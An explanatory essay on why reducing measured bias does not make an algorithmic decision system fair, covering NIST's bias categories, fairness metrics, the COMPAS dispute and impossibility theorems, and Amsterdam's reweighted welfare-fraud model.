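# Why reducing bias does not by itself make an AI system fair, and how standards of fairness differ between cultures and change over time

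## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

Courts, employers, hospitals, banks and welfare offices use software to score people on, for example, how likely a defendant is to reoffend, a borrower is to repay a loan, or a claimant is to have made a mistake on a form. Researchers in the field of algorithmic fairness have devised many tests for bias in such systems and methods for reducing the bias those tests find. Several public bodies and researchers now hold that a system can pass these tests and still treat people unfairly.

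Section 3.7 of *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains one of the most direct official statements of this claim: "Systems in which harmful biases are mitigated are not necessarily fair." NIST adds that perceptions of fairness differ among cultures and may shift with the application, and that AI can increase the speed and scale of biases. NIST is a federal agency that develops technical standards. The section is part of its AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. NIST (2026) has since drafted a successor to the framework.

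Harmful bias is a systematic error or skew in a system, its data or its use that disadvantages some people. Bias mitigation is any step taken to reduce an identified bias, such as reweighting the training data or removing an input. NIST gives examples of systems whose predictions are "somewhat balanced across demographic groups". People with disabilities may still be unable to use these systems, and so may people affected by the digital divide, who lack an internet connection, a device or the skills to use it. These systems may also widen existing disparities.

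A fairness test can miss people whom the software never assesses. For example, the software behind an online benefits form might approve men and women at the same rate. A blind claimant whose screen reader cannot handle the form would never reach the software's assessment, so the approval rates would not include her. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) make the general point in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that an evaluation covering only the people a model scores may overlook unfairness in how those people, and not others, came to be scored.

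In its sentence about cultures, NIST writes of perceptions of fairness, which surveys and experiments can study, and leaves open whether one culture's view is better than another's. It also mentions shifts between applications, such as lending and medicine, but not shifts over the years. The claim that standards change within one country over time therefore needs separate historical evidence.

### Three kinds of bias

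NIST sorts AI bias into three categories, which are systemic bias, computational and statistical bias, and human-cognitive bias. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) defines them in more detail.

Systemic bias comes from institutional procedures that favour some social groups and disadvantage others. It does not require anyone to be prejudiced, since most of the staff may simply be following existing rules. Schwartz and colleagues also include everyday infrastructure designed without disabled people in mind.

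Computational and statistical bias is systematic error in the data or the processing. It often arises because a sample does not represent the population. Unlike random errors, systematic errors do not cancel out on average. For example, if developers train a face recognition tool only on light-skinned faces, it may fail on dark-skinned ones.

Human-cognitive bias is bias in how people interpret a system's output or fill in what is missing from it. When NIST announced the publication in March 2022, it gave the example of a person's neighbourhood influencing whether the authorities see that person as a crime suspect. All three kinds of bias can occur without any intent to discriminate.

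Most mitigation deals with computational bias. Schwartz and colleagues complain that efforts remain focused on whether datasets are representative and algorithms are fair, work they call vital but incomplete. NIST illustrated its announcement with an iceberg, showing technical biases above the waterline and human and systemic biases below it.

A finding about American bail decisions shows that the kinds can occur separately. Alex Albright's 2019 study, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, looked at judges who received recommendations based on risk scores but were free to depart from them. The judges more often overrode the recommendations for Black defendants than for white ones by imposing cash bail where it had not been recommended. Testing the score alone would not have revealed this difference. The finding also implies that following the score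 more closely would have removed one source of unequal treatment.

The claim about speed and scale also has two sides. A prejudiced official harms people whose cases she handles, while a biased rule in software can affect every case in every office on the same day. Schwartz and colleagues warn that this allows discrimination at a speed and scale far beyond older practices. But a correction to the software also applies to every case, and some scholars argue that algorithmic decisions reduce bias on the whole. NIST's cautious wording ("can potentially increase") is therefore appropriate. Determining whether software has increased or reduced bias in a given case requires comparing it with the human process it replaced.

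### A skew in the numbers and a judgement about people

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "bias", which some writers use to mean a measurable skew and others to mean a wrong. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, follow the philosopher Thomas Kelly in defining bias as the "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". A coin that lands heads six times in ten is biased in this sense but wrongs nobody. Conversely, a financial questionnaire that asks everyone, including US citizens, about their green card treats people alike but serves them badly, because it ignores a difference that matters. Waters and Honenberger recommend that anyone who alleges bias name the symmetry the system breaks and say whether breaking it is undesirable in that setting, and why.

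Data can show that a system breaks a symmetry, but explaining why that matters requires a judgement about what an institution owes to people. "Fairness" refers to this judgement. *Defining bias in AI-systems* (Lindloff and Siegert, 2025) therefore objects to treating "biased" and "fair" as opposites, since that implies an unbiased model must be fair.

Statistical bias and unfairness differ in two kinds of case. In the first, the data are accurate but the world they describe is unjust. The average Black American has less wealth and income than the average white American, so a bank's model may score Black applicants lower on average even if it makes no statistical error and isn't given applicants' race. If past discrimination caused the gap, the philosopher Deborah Hellman argues, the bank has a moral reason not to perpetuate the injustice, though other reasons may outweigh it. Mitchell and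 colleagues argue that if crime could be measured perfectly, the data would be free of bias in the statistical sense but not in the normative one, because crime rates partly reflect how a society defines crime.

In the other kind of case, there is no gap between groups. Suppose a welfare office's software wrongly rejects three in ten eligible claimants in every group. A test that compares groups would not detect a problem, but each rejected claimant could still complain that she got less than the office owed her, however others were treated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such complaints non-comparative, and notes that some scholars would class them as matters of "justice" and reserve "fairness" for comparisons.

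Some complaints are about outcomes, such as who receives money and who is harmed by mistakes. Others are about procedure. A claimant may lose a benefit she had no right to and still object that nobody gave her reasons or a chance to respond. Reasons help people find and correct errors, and some philosophers think respect requires giving them even when there is no error.

Fairness also raises the question of whether an institution should use the system at all. NIST says that everyone involved shares responsibility for determining whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool for the purpose. Statistical tests cannot settle this. Mitchell and colleagues describe a judge who must choose between releasing a defendant, setting bail and detaining him. A measure of fairness can show whether the judge spreads detention evenly across groups, but not whether the court should have offered something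 else, such as a text message to remind the defendant of the date, or money for transport and childcare. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, likewise tells organisations that fairness under data protection law is broader than discrimination and can depend too much on context for technical approaches alone to be enough.

### The measures, worked out for 100 people

The tests use simple arithmetic. In an invented example, a welfare office receives claims from 100 people, 50 in group A and 50 in group B. Software flags some of the claims for investigation, and the office later learns which claims contained an error.

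| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, claim has an error (rightly flagged) | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Flagged, claim is correct (wrongly flagged) | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Not flagged, claim has an error (missed) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Not flagged, claim is correct (rightly left alone) | 27 | 36 | 63 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Every measure divides some of these numbers by others.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
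|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | claims with an error ÷ all claims | 15/50 = 30% | 10/50 = 20% | 25/100 = 25% |
| Share flagged | flagged ÷ all claims | 20/50 = 40% | 10/50 = 20% | 30/100 = 30% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all correct claims | 8/35 = 23% | 4/40 = 10% | 12/75 = 16% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 8/20 = 40% | 4/10 = 40% | 12/30 = 40% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ all claims | 8/50 = 16% | 4/50 = 8% | 12/100 = 12% |
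| Chance of an error if flagged | rightly flagged ÷ all flagged | 12/20 = 60% | 6/10 = 60% | 18/30 = 60% |
| Chance of an error if not flagged | missed ÷ all not flagged | 3/30 = 10% | 4/40 = 10% | 7/70 = 10% |

The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the outcome the software predicts. Demographic parity holds when the software selects or flags the same share of each group. It does not hold here, because the software flags 40% of one group and 20% of the other. Calibration holds when a given score means the same probability of the outcome in every group. This software has only two scores, "flagged" and "not flagged", and it is calibrated because, in both groups, the chance of an error is 60% with a flag and 10% without one.

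The three measures with "false" in their names are easy to confuse because they all count the same twelve wrongly flagged people. The false positive rate divides that count by everyone whose claim is correct (16%), the false discovery rate by everyone flagged (40%), and the false positive share by the whole group (12%). Specialists confuse them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to have the trait, which is the false discovery rate. The table uses the standard formulas from *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019).

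Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the false positive rate is closer to the viewpoint of the people being assessed, who want to know how likely they are to be investigated even if their claims are in order. The false discovery rate is closer to the viewpoint of the office, which knows whom it has flagged and wants to know how many of those investigations will be wasted. In the invented office, the manager can truthfully say that a flag means the same thing in both groups. But a claimant in group A with a correct form can also truthfully say that she is more than twice as likely to be investigated as a claimant in group B with a correct form. Where base rates differ, no system that makes mistakes can in general satisfy both of them.

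How much a gap between groups matters depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. If flagged claimants lose their payments for three months, group A has reason to object to its higher false positive rate. If they get a phone call offering help with the form, the same rate may be a small advantage.

Filling in the table also requires knowing which claims really had an error. In practice, developers have a label, the recorded outcome that they train a model to predict, and it may differ from what the model's users care about. For example, an employer who wants reliable staff may have only references from earlier employers. If those employers judged women more harshly than men for the same absences, the label contains their prejudice, and a model can reproduce that prejudice and still score very well on every measure calculated from the label.

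Removing a sensitive input does not solve the problem either, because the model can still use proxies, which are permitted inputs that carry information about a protected trait. Where housing is segregated, for example, postcodes are closely linked to race, so a lender's model that uses postcodes may produce much the same results as one that uses race.

Someone must also choose which groups to compare. The usual choice is protected groups, meaning people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as sex, race or disability. The list varies from place to place, and Mitchell and colleagues note that even which racial groups are salient often depends on the cultural context. Cultural differences can therefore affect the test through the choice of groups, before any results are calculated.

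In law, disparate treatment (direct discrimination in Europe) means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. An office would do this if it set its software to add risk points for being a woman. Disparate impact (indirect discrimination in Europe) means that a neutral rule burdens one group more without sufficient justification. If A and B were protected groups, a rule that flagged A twice as often as B without using group membership could be disparate impact, depending on whether the office's reasons justified it.

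### Whether the claim is trivially true

A sceptic can accept all of this and still find NIST's sentence about mitigation uninformative. Whatever tests a system has passed, a critic can name something further that fairness requires, so "mitigated but not necessarily fair" is true of every system, even the best one imaginable. The words "not necessarily" weaken the claim further, because a single unusual case is enough to make it true.

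Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, includes "unjust" outcomes related to a person's or group's attributes in the definition of algorithmic bias. Under that definition, a system truly free of algorithmic bias would produce no such outcomes, so much of NIST's warning would not apply to it. A claim whose truth depends on the choice of definition is not much use to an engineer.

The objection seems right when the claim is stated on its own, but it is no longer persuasive once someone sets the standard of fairness before looking at the system and takes it from a source other than the bias test. That source could be a statute, the institution's stated purpose, or the views of the people affected, if someone collected them beforehand. The evidence for the claim would then be a system that failed this standard even though its developers had measured a bias and reduced it. Such a case should count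 for less if critics thought of the standard only after seeing the results.

American disability law supplies a standard of this sort. Schwartz and colleagues explain that claims under the Americans with Disabilities Act often concern "screen out", in which a person does badly on an assessment because of a disability and loses a job opportunity as a result. The Act may also require an employer to adapt the process for that particular person. For example, disabled and non-disabled applicants might have the same pass rate on a timed video test, but one applicant with a stammer might fail because the software treats her pauses as a lack of fluency. She may still have a claim despite the equal pass rates. Schwartz and colleagues likewise conclude that eliminating discrepancies between groups will not necessarily prevent screen out. This point concerns what the law requires and is not evidence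 of how often such failures happen.

That requires evidence from actual systems, with figures from before and after the mitigation and some explanation of why the failure occurred. If systems that passed their bias tests also consistently met the standards people had set independently, NIST's sentence would still be true in principle, but developers could safely ignore it. The best evidence that it matters in practice would be cases in which the mitigation itself shifted the burden from one group to another, because the complaints would come from people the mitigation had made worse off.

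## COMPAS and the conflict between measures of fairness

In the invented welfare office, the manager and the claimant each cited a correct figure and drew opposite conclusions. A real dispute of this kind began in May 2016, when ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, reported that a program called COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. ProPublica wrote that such scores inform decisions about release at every stage of a criminal case, starting with the size of a bond.

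Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software gives each of them a score from 1 to 10. Scores up to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 or more as high. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists the subjects the questions cover: earlier arrests, crime among friends and family, work, housing, drug use and personality. None of them asks about race. Critics have described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs, but according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of those items record a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. (Equivant is the current name of the maker, Northpointe.)

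### The Broward County figures

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county mainly used the score to decide whom to release before trial. They matched names and birth dates to criminal records up to April 2016, then checked 400 cases and found mistakes in about 4%. They counted defendants as reoffending if police booked them into jail for a new offence within two years, the period the score is meant to cover. They did not count traffic tickets or missed court dates. For the comparison by race, they treated medium and high scores as "higher risk" and included only people with two years of records.

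| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate (arrested again ÷ everyone) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk labels that proved right | 63% | 59% |

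ProPublica based its case on two kinds of error, false positives and false negatives. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, the software had rated 48% of white defendants low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants. The gap in false positives remained when the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more as higher risk, with rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

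Differences in criminal record explained only part of the gap in risk labels between Black and white defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, looked only at people who had not reoffended and found that the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

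Northpointe replied in July 2016 that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. The company considered a score fair if it meant the same risk for everyone who received it, and the last row of the table supports the company. Among defendants labeled higher-risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. This small gap runs in the opposite direction from the bias ProPublica reported. Other researchers checked each score and found the scores approximately calibrated by race.

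Both sides' numbers were correct and came from the same eight counts. ProPublica grouped people by whether they went on to reoffend and checked how the software had labelled them, while Northpointe grouped them by label and checked how many went on to reoffend.

Northpointe's defence holds for race but not for sex. In ProPublica's data, 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so a judge who interpreted a high score the same way for both sexes would have overestimated the risk from women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

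ProPublica also made a mistake with people whose scores were too recent for a two-year follow-up, dropping those who had not reoffended but keeping those who had. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this, which lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes Northpointe's measure, the share of labels that prove right, but has little effect on the error rates ProPublica had criticized.

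### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that some gap in error rates was unavoidable. Her argument depends on the base rate, *p*, and two other quantities. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flags that are correct (one minus the false discovery rate). The true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of true cases that the software flags.

Take a group of N people. It contains *p*N true cases, and the software catches TPR × *p*N of them. These are the right flags, and they make up a share PPV of all flags, so the number of wrong flags must be TPR × *p*N × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)N people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate:

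**False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR**

This follows from arithmetic and holds for any set of yes-or-no predictions, whether a computer or a judge makes them. If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, their false positive rates can match only if their TPRs differ. An example with two groups of 1,000, each with a PPV and TPR of 0.6, shows how much their false positive rates can differ.

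| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Rightly flagged (60% of reoffenders) | 300 | 120 |
| All flagged (rightly flagged ÷ 0.6) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

The same share of flagged people reoffend in both groups, and the software flags the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the group with more reoffenders. The other group gets fewer flags overall, so it has fewer wrong flags, spread over more people who will not reoffend.

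The identity also gives a rough estimate of how much of the Broward gap the difference in base rates accounts for. Combining the white defendants' PPV and TPR with the Black defendants' base rate of 51% gives a false positive rate of 38%. The actual rates were 23% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants, so on this calculation the difference in base rates produces most, but not all, of the gap.

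Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, such as "30% likely to reoffend". They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group with a score of 30%, 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
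- **Balance for the positive class:** people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a method can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the method predicts perfectly. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who reoffend, so the group's average score equals its base rate, *p*. If *y* is the average score of those who reoffend and *x* is the average score of those who do not, then *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. When *p* differs, that is possible only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, so every reoffender scores 100% and everyone else scores zero. With base rates of 50% and 20% and *y* at 0.6, people who will not reoffend average 0.4 in one group and 0.1 in the other,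 as in the table.

The proof also applies outside courts and computing. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women than in men. Unless the test is perfect, either its probabilities must be skewed for at least one sex, or its average risk estimate for healthy people or for carriers must be higher in one sex than in the other.

Some philosophers have proposed a weaker condition than calibration, called base rate tracking, which requires only that the difference between two groups' average scores equal the difference between their base rates. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proved that this condition also conflicts with equal error rates, except in trivial cases. The equation above suggests why. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, a group's average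 score rises by *y* − *x* for each unit increase in its base rate. Base rate tracking requires *y* − *x* to equal 1, which again means perfect prediction.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem allows several measures to improve at once, although people sometimes read it as proof that any gain on one is a loss on another. If better data raised PPV and TPR from 0.6 to 0.8 in both groups of 1,000, the false positive rates would fall from 40% and 10% to 20% and 5%. Flags would be more reliable, the software would miss fewer reoffenders, and the gap between the groups' false positive rates would halve. The ratio of those rates would still be four to one, so critics who compare ratios would see no improvement in fairness, although half as many people in each group would be wrongly flagged.

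The theorem also does not rule out coming close on all the measures at once. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version, in which approximately meeting the three conditions requires either nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but the bound in their proof is loose. If the conditions need hold only to within 5%, it allows base rates to differ by about 32 percentage points, and the gap in Broward County was 12.

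*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) found that such tolerances can leave considerable room. With gaps between groups of up to five percentage points allowed in the false positive rate, the share of cases missed and PPV, many combinations of rates were possible, provided the base rates differed by less than about 20 points. The paper also reports a search of five real datasets for lists of people that would meet all three conditions when three in every ten names on the list were wrong. For employment in New York, where base rates ran from 42% to 50% across racial groups, such lists existed at every length. For a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, the search found none.

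These results are encouraging, but the search used the true outcomes to pick the names. It therefore shows that a nearly balanced list exists, but a model trained on past data might not find it. A five-point margin is also wide when errors are rare, since false positive rates of 2% and 7% would pass.

Chouldechova considered keeping PPV equal in Broward County while lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level. The software would then have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with the 28% it actually missed. The alternative is to give up equal PPV and match both of the white defendants' error rates. By the same identity, about 70% of the Black defendants labeled higher-risk would then have reoffended, compared with 59% of the white defendants given that label. Black defendants would have needed to look riskier than white defendants to get the label.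 A court could do this by setting a separate cutoff for each race, which many people would regard as unfair in itself.

Another method keeps calibration and equalises a single kind of error. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that this is sometimes feasible, but only by randomly replacing some predictions for the more accurately predicted group with that group's average. A defendant whose record pointed clearly towards release could lose that advantage at random. Equalising one kind of error this way also widened the gap in the other. The paper concludes that calibration and equal errors are incompatible where both kinds of error matter, as in criminal justice.

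### Arrests and crimes

All of these figures count an arrest as an offence. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some of the people who count as not reoffending in the Broward data probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, the measured base rates are wrong, and so is every measure that depends on them.

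Suppose that 500 of every 1,000 people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, and that police catch 80% of them in one and 40% in the other. The records will show base rates of 40% and 20%. A score perfectly calibrated to these records will rate people in the more heavily policed neighbourhood as twice as likely to reoffend, though the true rates are the same. Northpointe's claim that a score meant the same risk for everyone was therefore a claim about the risk of arrest. ProPublica's count of false positives also relied on arrest records, so it may have included people who reoffended without being caught.

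It is uncertain how much of the gap between 51% and 39% this measurement error explains. Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that part of the difference in reoffending is real and results from racial disadvantage. If so, perfect crime records would reduce the conflict between the measures but not end it.

### Which measures fairness requires

Chouldechova illustrates the case for equal error rates with a hypothetical court that adds a year to the sentence of everyone labelled higher-risk. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentence would then differ between the races by a year multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the Broward figures, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended. Kleinberg and colleagues make the related point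 that such people have done nothing to warrant their higher scores.

The argument for calibration is that it gives judges no reason to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. They would have a reason if they knew that a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for one race and a 45% risk for another.

Hedden argues that only calibration could be a requirement of fairness, and that unequal error rates do not make a prediction unfair. In his thought experiment, each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. The predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. No one could make better predictions, and the room affects neither the predictions nor the coin flips.

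In room A, twelve people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten people have coins with a 60% chance and ten have coins with a 40% chance. If the coins land as expected, each room has ten heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B. The predictor misses 10% of the heads in room A and 40% in room B, and its predictions of heads are right 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B. These rates differ because the chances in room B are all closer to 50%, which makes the outcomes harder to predict. This predictor can violate all of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden examines except calibration within groups.

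If the predictor is fair, as it seems to be, none of the ten criteria it violates can be a necessary condition of fairness. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room number, is a basis of historical oppression and influences the features that a score uses. He also accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness. His argument concerns predictions, which may be fair even when the decisions made with them are not.

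The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen rejects even the exception for calibration. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, he points out that people do not think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring entails unfair bias. For instance, an employer may find that the same interview mark predicts success a little better for one group of applicants than for another, without anyone concluding that the interviews were unfair. He sees no reason to judge an algorithm differently, so he is open in principle to adjusting scores afterwards to counteract unequal false positive rates.

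*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to the coin example that Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. A coin's label states a fact about that coin, whereas COMPAS estimates a defendant's risk from how other people with similar answers behaved. Hertweck and her co-authors think this difference matters morally, so fairness might require a criterion for people that it does not require for coins.

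This objection seems right about courts, but it does not establish which criterion to adopt. Hedden's example still shows that a gap in error rates is not enough to show whether a system is fair, because someone also has to find out what caused the gap.

Passing every test would not show that a system is fair either. Kleinberg and colleagues note that when base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score satisfies all three of their conditions, though such scores would be useless to a court.

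### Changing the decision

Green thinks the dispute is framed too narrowly. He calls the usual approach formal algorithmic fairness because it examines a single decision in isolation, as a college would if it compared applicants' test scores without considering what schools they went to. He argues that the theorem is troubling because of conditions outside the score, namely that social disadvantage makes the base rates differ and that courts respond to high risk by locking people up.

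He proposes to work on both. Education, welfare and affordable housing can reduce crime in disadvantaged communities and so narrow the gap in base rates. Courts can also detain fewer people, or respond to a high score with support. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. He also cites research in which detention prevented crime in the short term but made defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect. His plan still includes software, for example to find people who qualify for help or to clear old criminal records.

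The theorem still holds for a score that directs people to housing support. Its error rates will be unequal if base rates differ, but the people with a complaint will be those it misses. Green's proposal also leaves the hardest cases unresolved, since few courts would release every defendant accused of serious violence. Hedden disagrees with Green about much else but also recommends looking beyond the algorithm, to criminal justice reform or to how courts act on its predictions.

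Institutions that keep using a score still have to choose between measures of fairness, as Amsterdam did when it corrected a welfare model. A draft European standard acknowledges that these measures conflict. Researchers have partly moved on from arguing about which measure is right. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, a chapter for a 2026 volume on the ethics of AI, Narayanan (2025) argues that the debate over whether algorithms can be fair is misguided. He writes that an algorithm's statistical properties tend to have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people", and that assessing harm requires studying the organisation that uses the algorithm.

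That fits the bail judges in Albright's study, who overrode the same recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones. It fits less well where a rule ties the penalty directly to the score, as in Chouldechova's example, where the gap in false positive rates leads to extra months in prison.

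## Amsterdam's corrected welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing a model to select welfare applications for investigation. That year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents receiving childcare benefits. Over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt and pushed some into poverty, and in 2021 the government resigned. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes how the city tried to avoid a similar scandal.

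### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and sends the suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit her home unannounced, and her payments may be delayed during the investigation. According to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

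The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their cases. People who receive too much welfare have to repay the excess, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the city's aim as keeping vulnerable residents out of debt, not catching as many fraudsters as possible. According to a projection in one internal document, the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

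Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity.

Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each input. The curve for an applicant's assets, for example, shows how much any given value raises or lowers the risk score. The model adds up these contributions, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs, so an official can see which facts raised a particular score. This is difficult with most machine-learning models. The system flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

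After the model flagged an application, one enforcement officer checked whether it needed investigating, a second investigated it, and an employee of another department made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled according to whether officials had considered the case "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. The cases were also unusual, because caseworkers had already picked them out as suspicious. More than half were labelled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

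### Four measures of one model

Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so journalists sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version of the model.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
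| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but worse for Dutch applicants on the fourth, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The base rates explain much of the disagreement. Dividing the false positive share in the table by the false positive rate gives the proportion of applications that were in order, which was 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch applicants. The other 60% and 47% were investigation-worthy. These high base rates suggest that the figures describe people whom caseworkers had already singled out, as in the training data, rather than ordinary applicants.

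The city chose to equalise the false positive share because its main concern was the harm of unwarranted investigations, and it wanted every group to bear that burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because officials need to check only the people the model flags. For the false positive rate, they would also need to know how many of the unflagged applications were in order.

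But the false positive share can understate the gap for honest applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged by the city's measure, but 70% more likely among people whose applications were in order. With these base rates, a model with equal false positive shares would still wrongly flag honest non-Dutch applicants about 31% more often than honest Dutch ones, because the same number of mistakes per 100 applicants would fall on fewer honest people.

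### Reweighting the training data

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the cases it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Measured by nationality, the model was more biased against migrants than the caseworkers were.

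The developers tried to correct only the skew by nationality. They used reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more in training and others for less. In an invented example of the standard method, 400 of 1,000 past investigations are of people with a non-Western nationality. Half of all the cases are investigation-worthy, so if nationality made no difference, half of each group would be.

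| | Actual cases | Cases if nationality made no difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 250 | 200 | 0.80 |
| Non-Western, in order | 150 | 200 | 1.33 |
| Western, investigation-worthy | 250 | 300 | 1.20 |
| Western, in order | 350 | 300 | 0.86 |

The weight is the third column divided by the second. The developers then retrain the model, with each case counting according to its weight. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts whether a case is investigation-worthy, so inputs that act as proxies for it help the model less. Amsterdam's weights followed this pattern, lowering the influence of non-Western applicants with errors and Western applicants without them, and raising the influence of the other two groups.

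The correction worked on the measure the city had chosen. The retrained model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants, although the gap between men and women remained. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed scrutiny. The city wrote in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

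Other gaps widened after reweighting. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and this disparity also grew. The city later confirmed through a spokesperson that its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children. The result for parents is some of the clearest evidence in the case that mitigating bias can shift a burden from one group to another, because it comes from comparing the model before and after reweighting.

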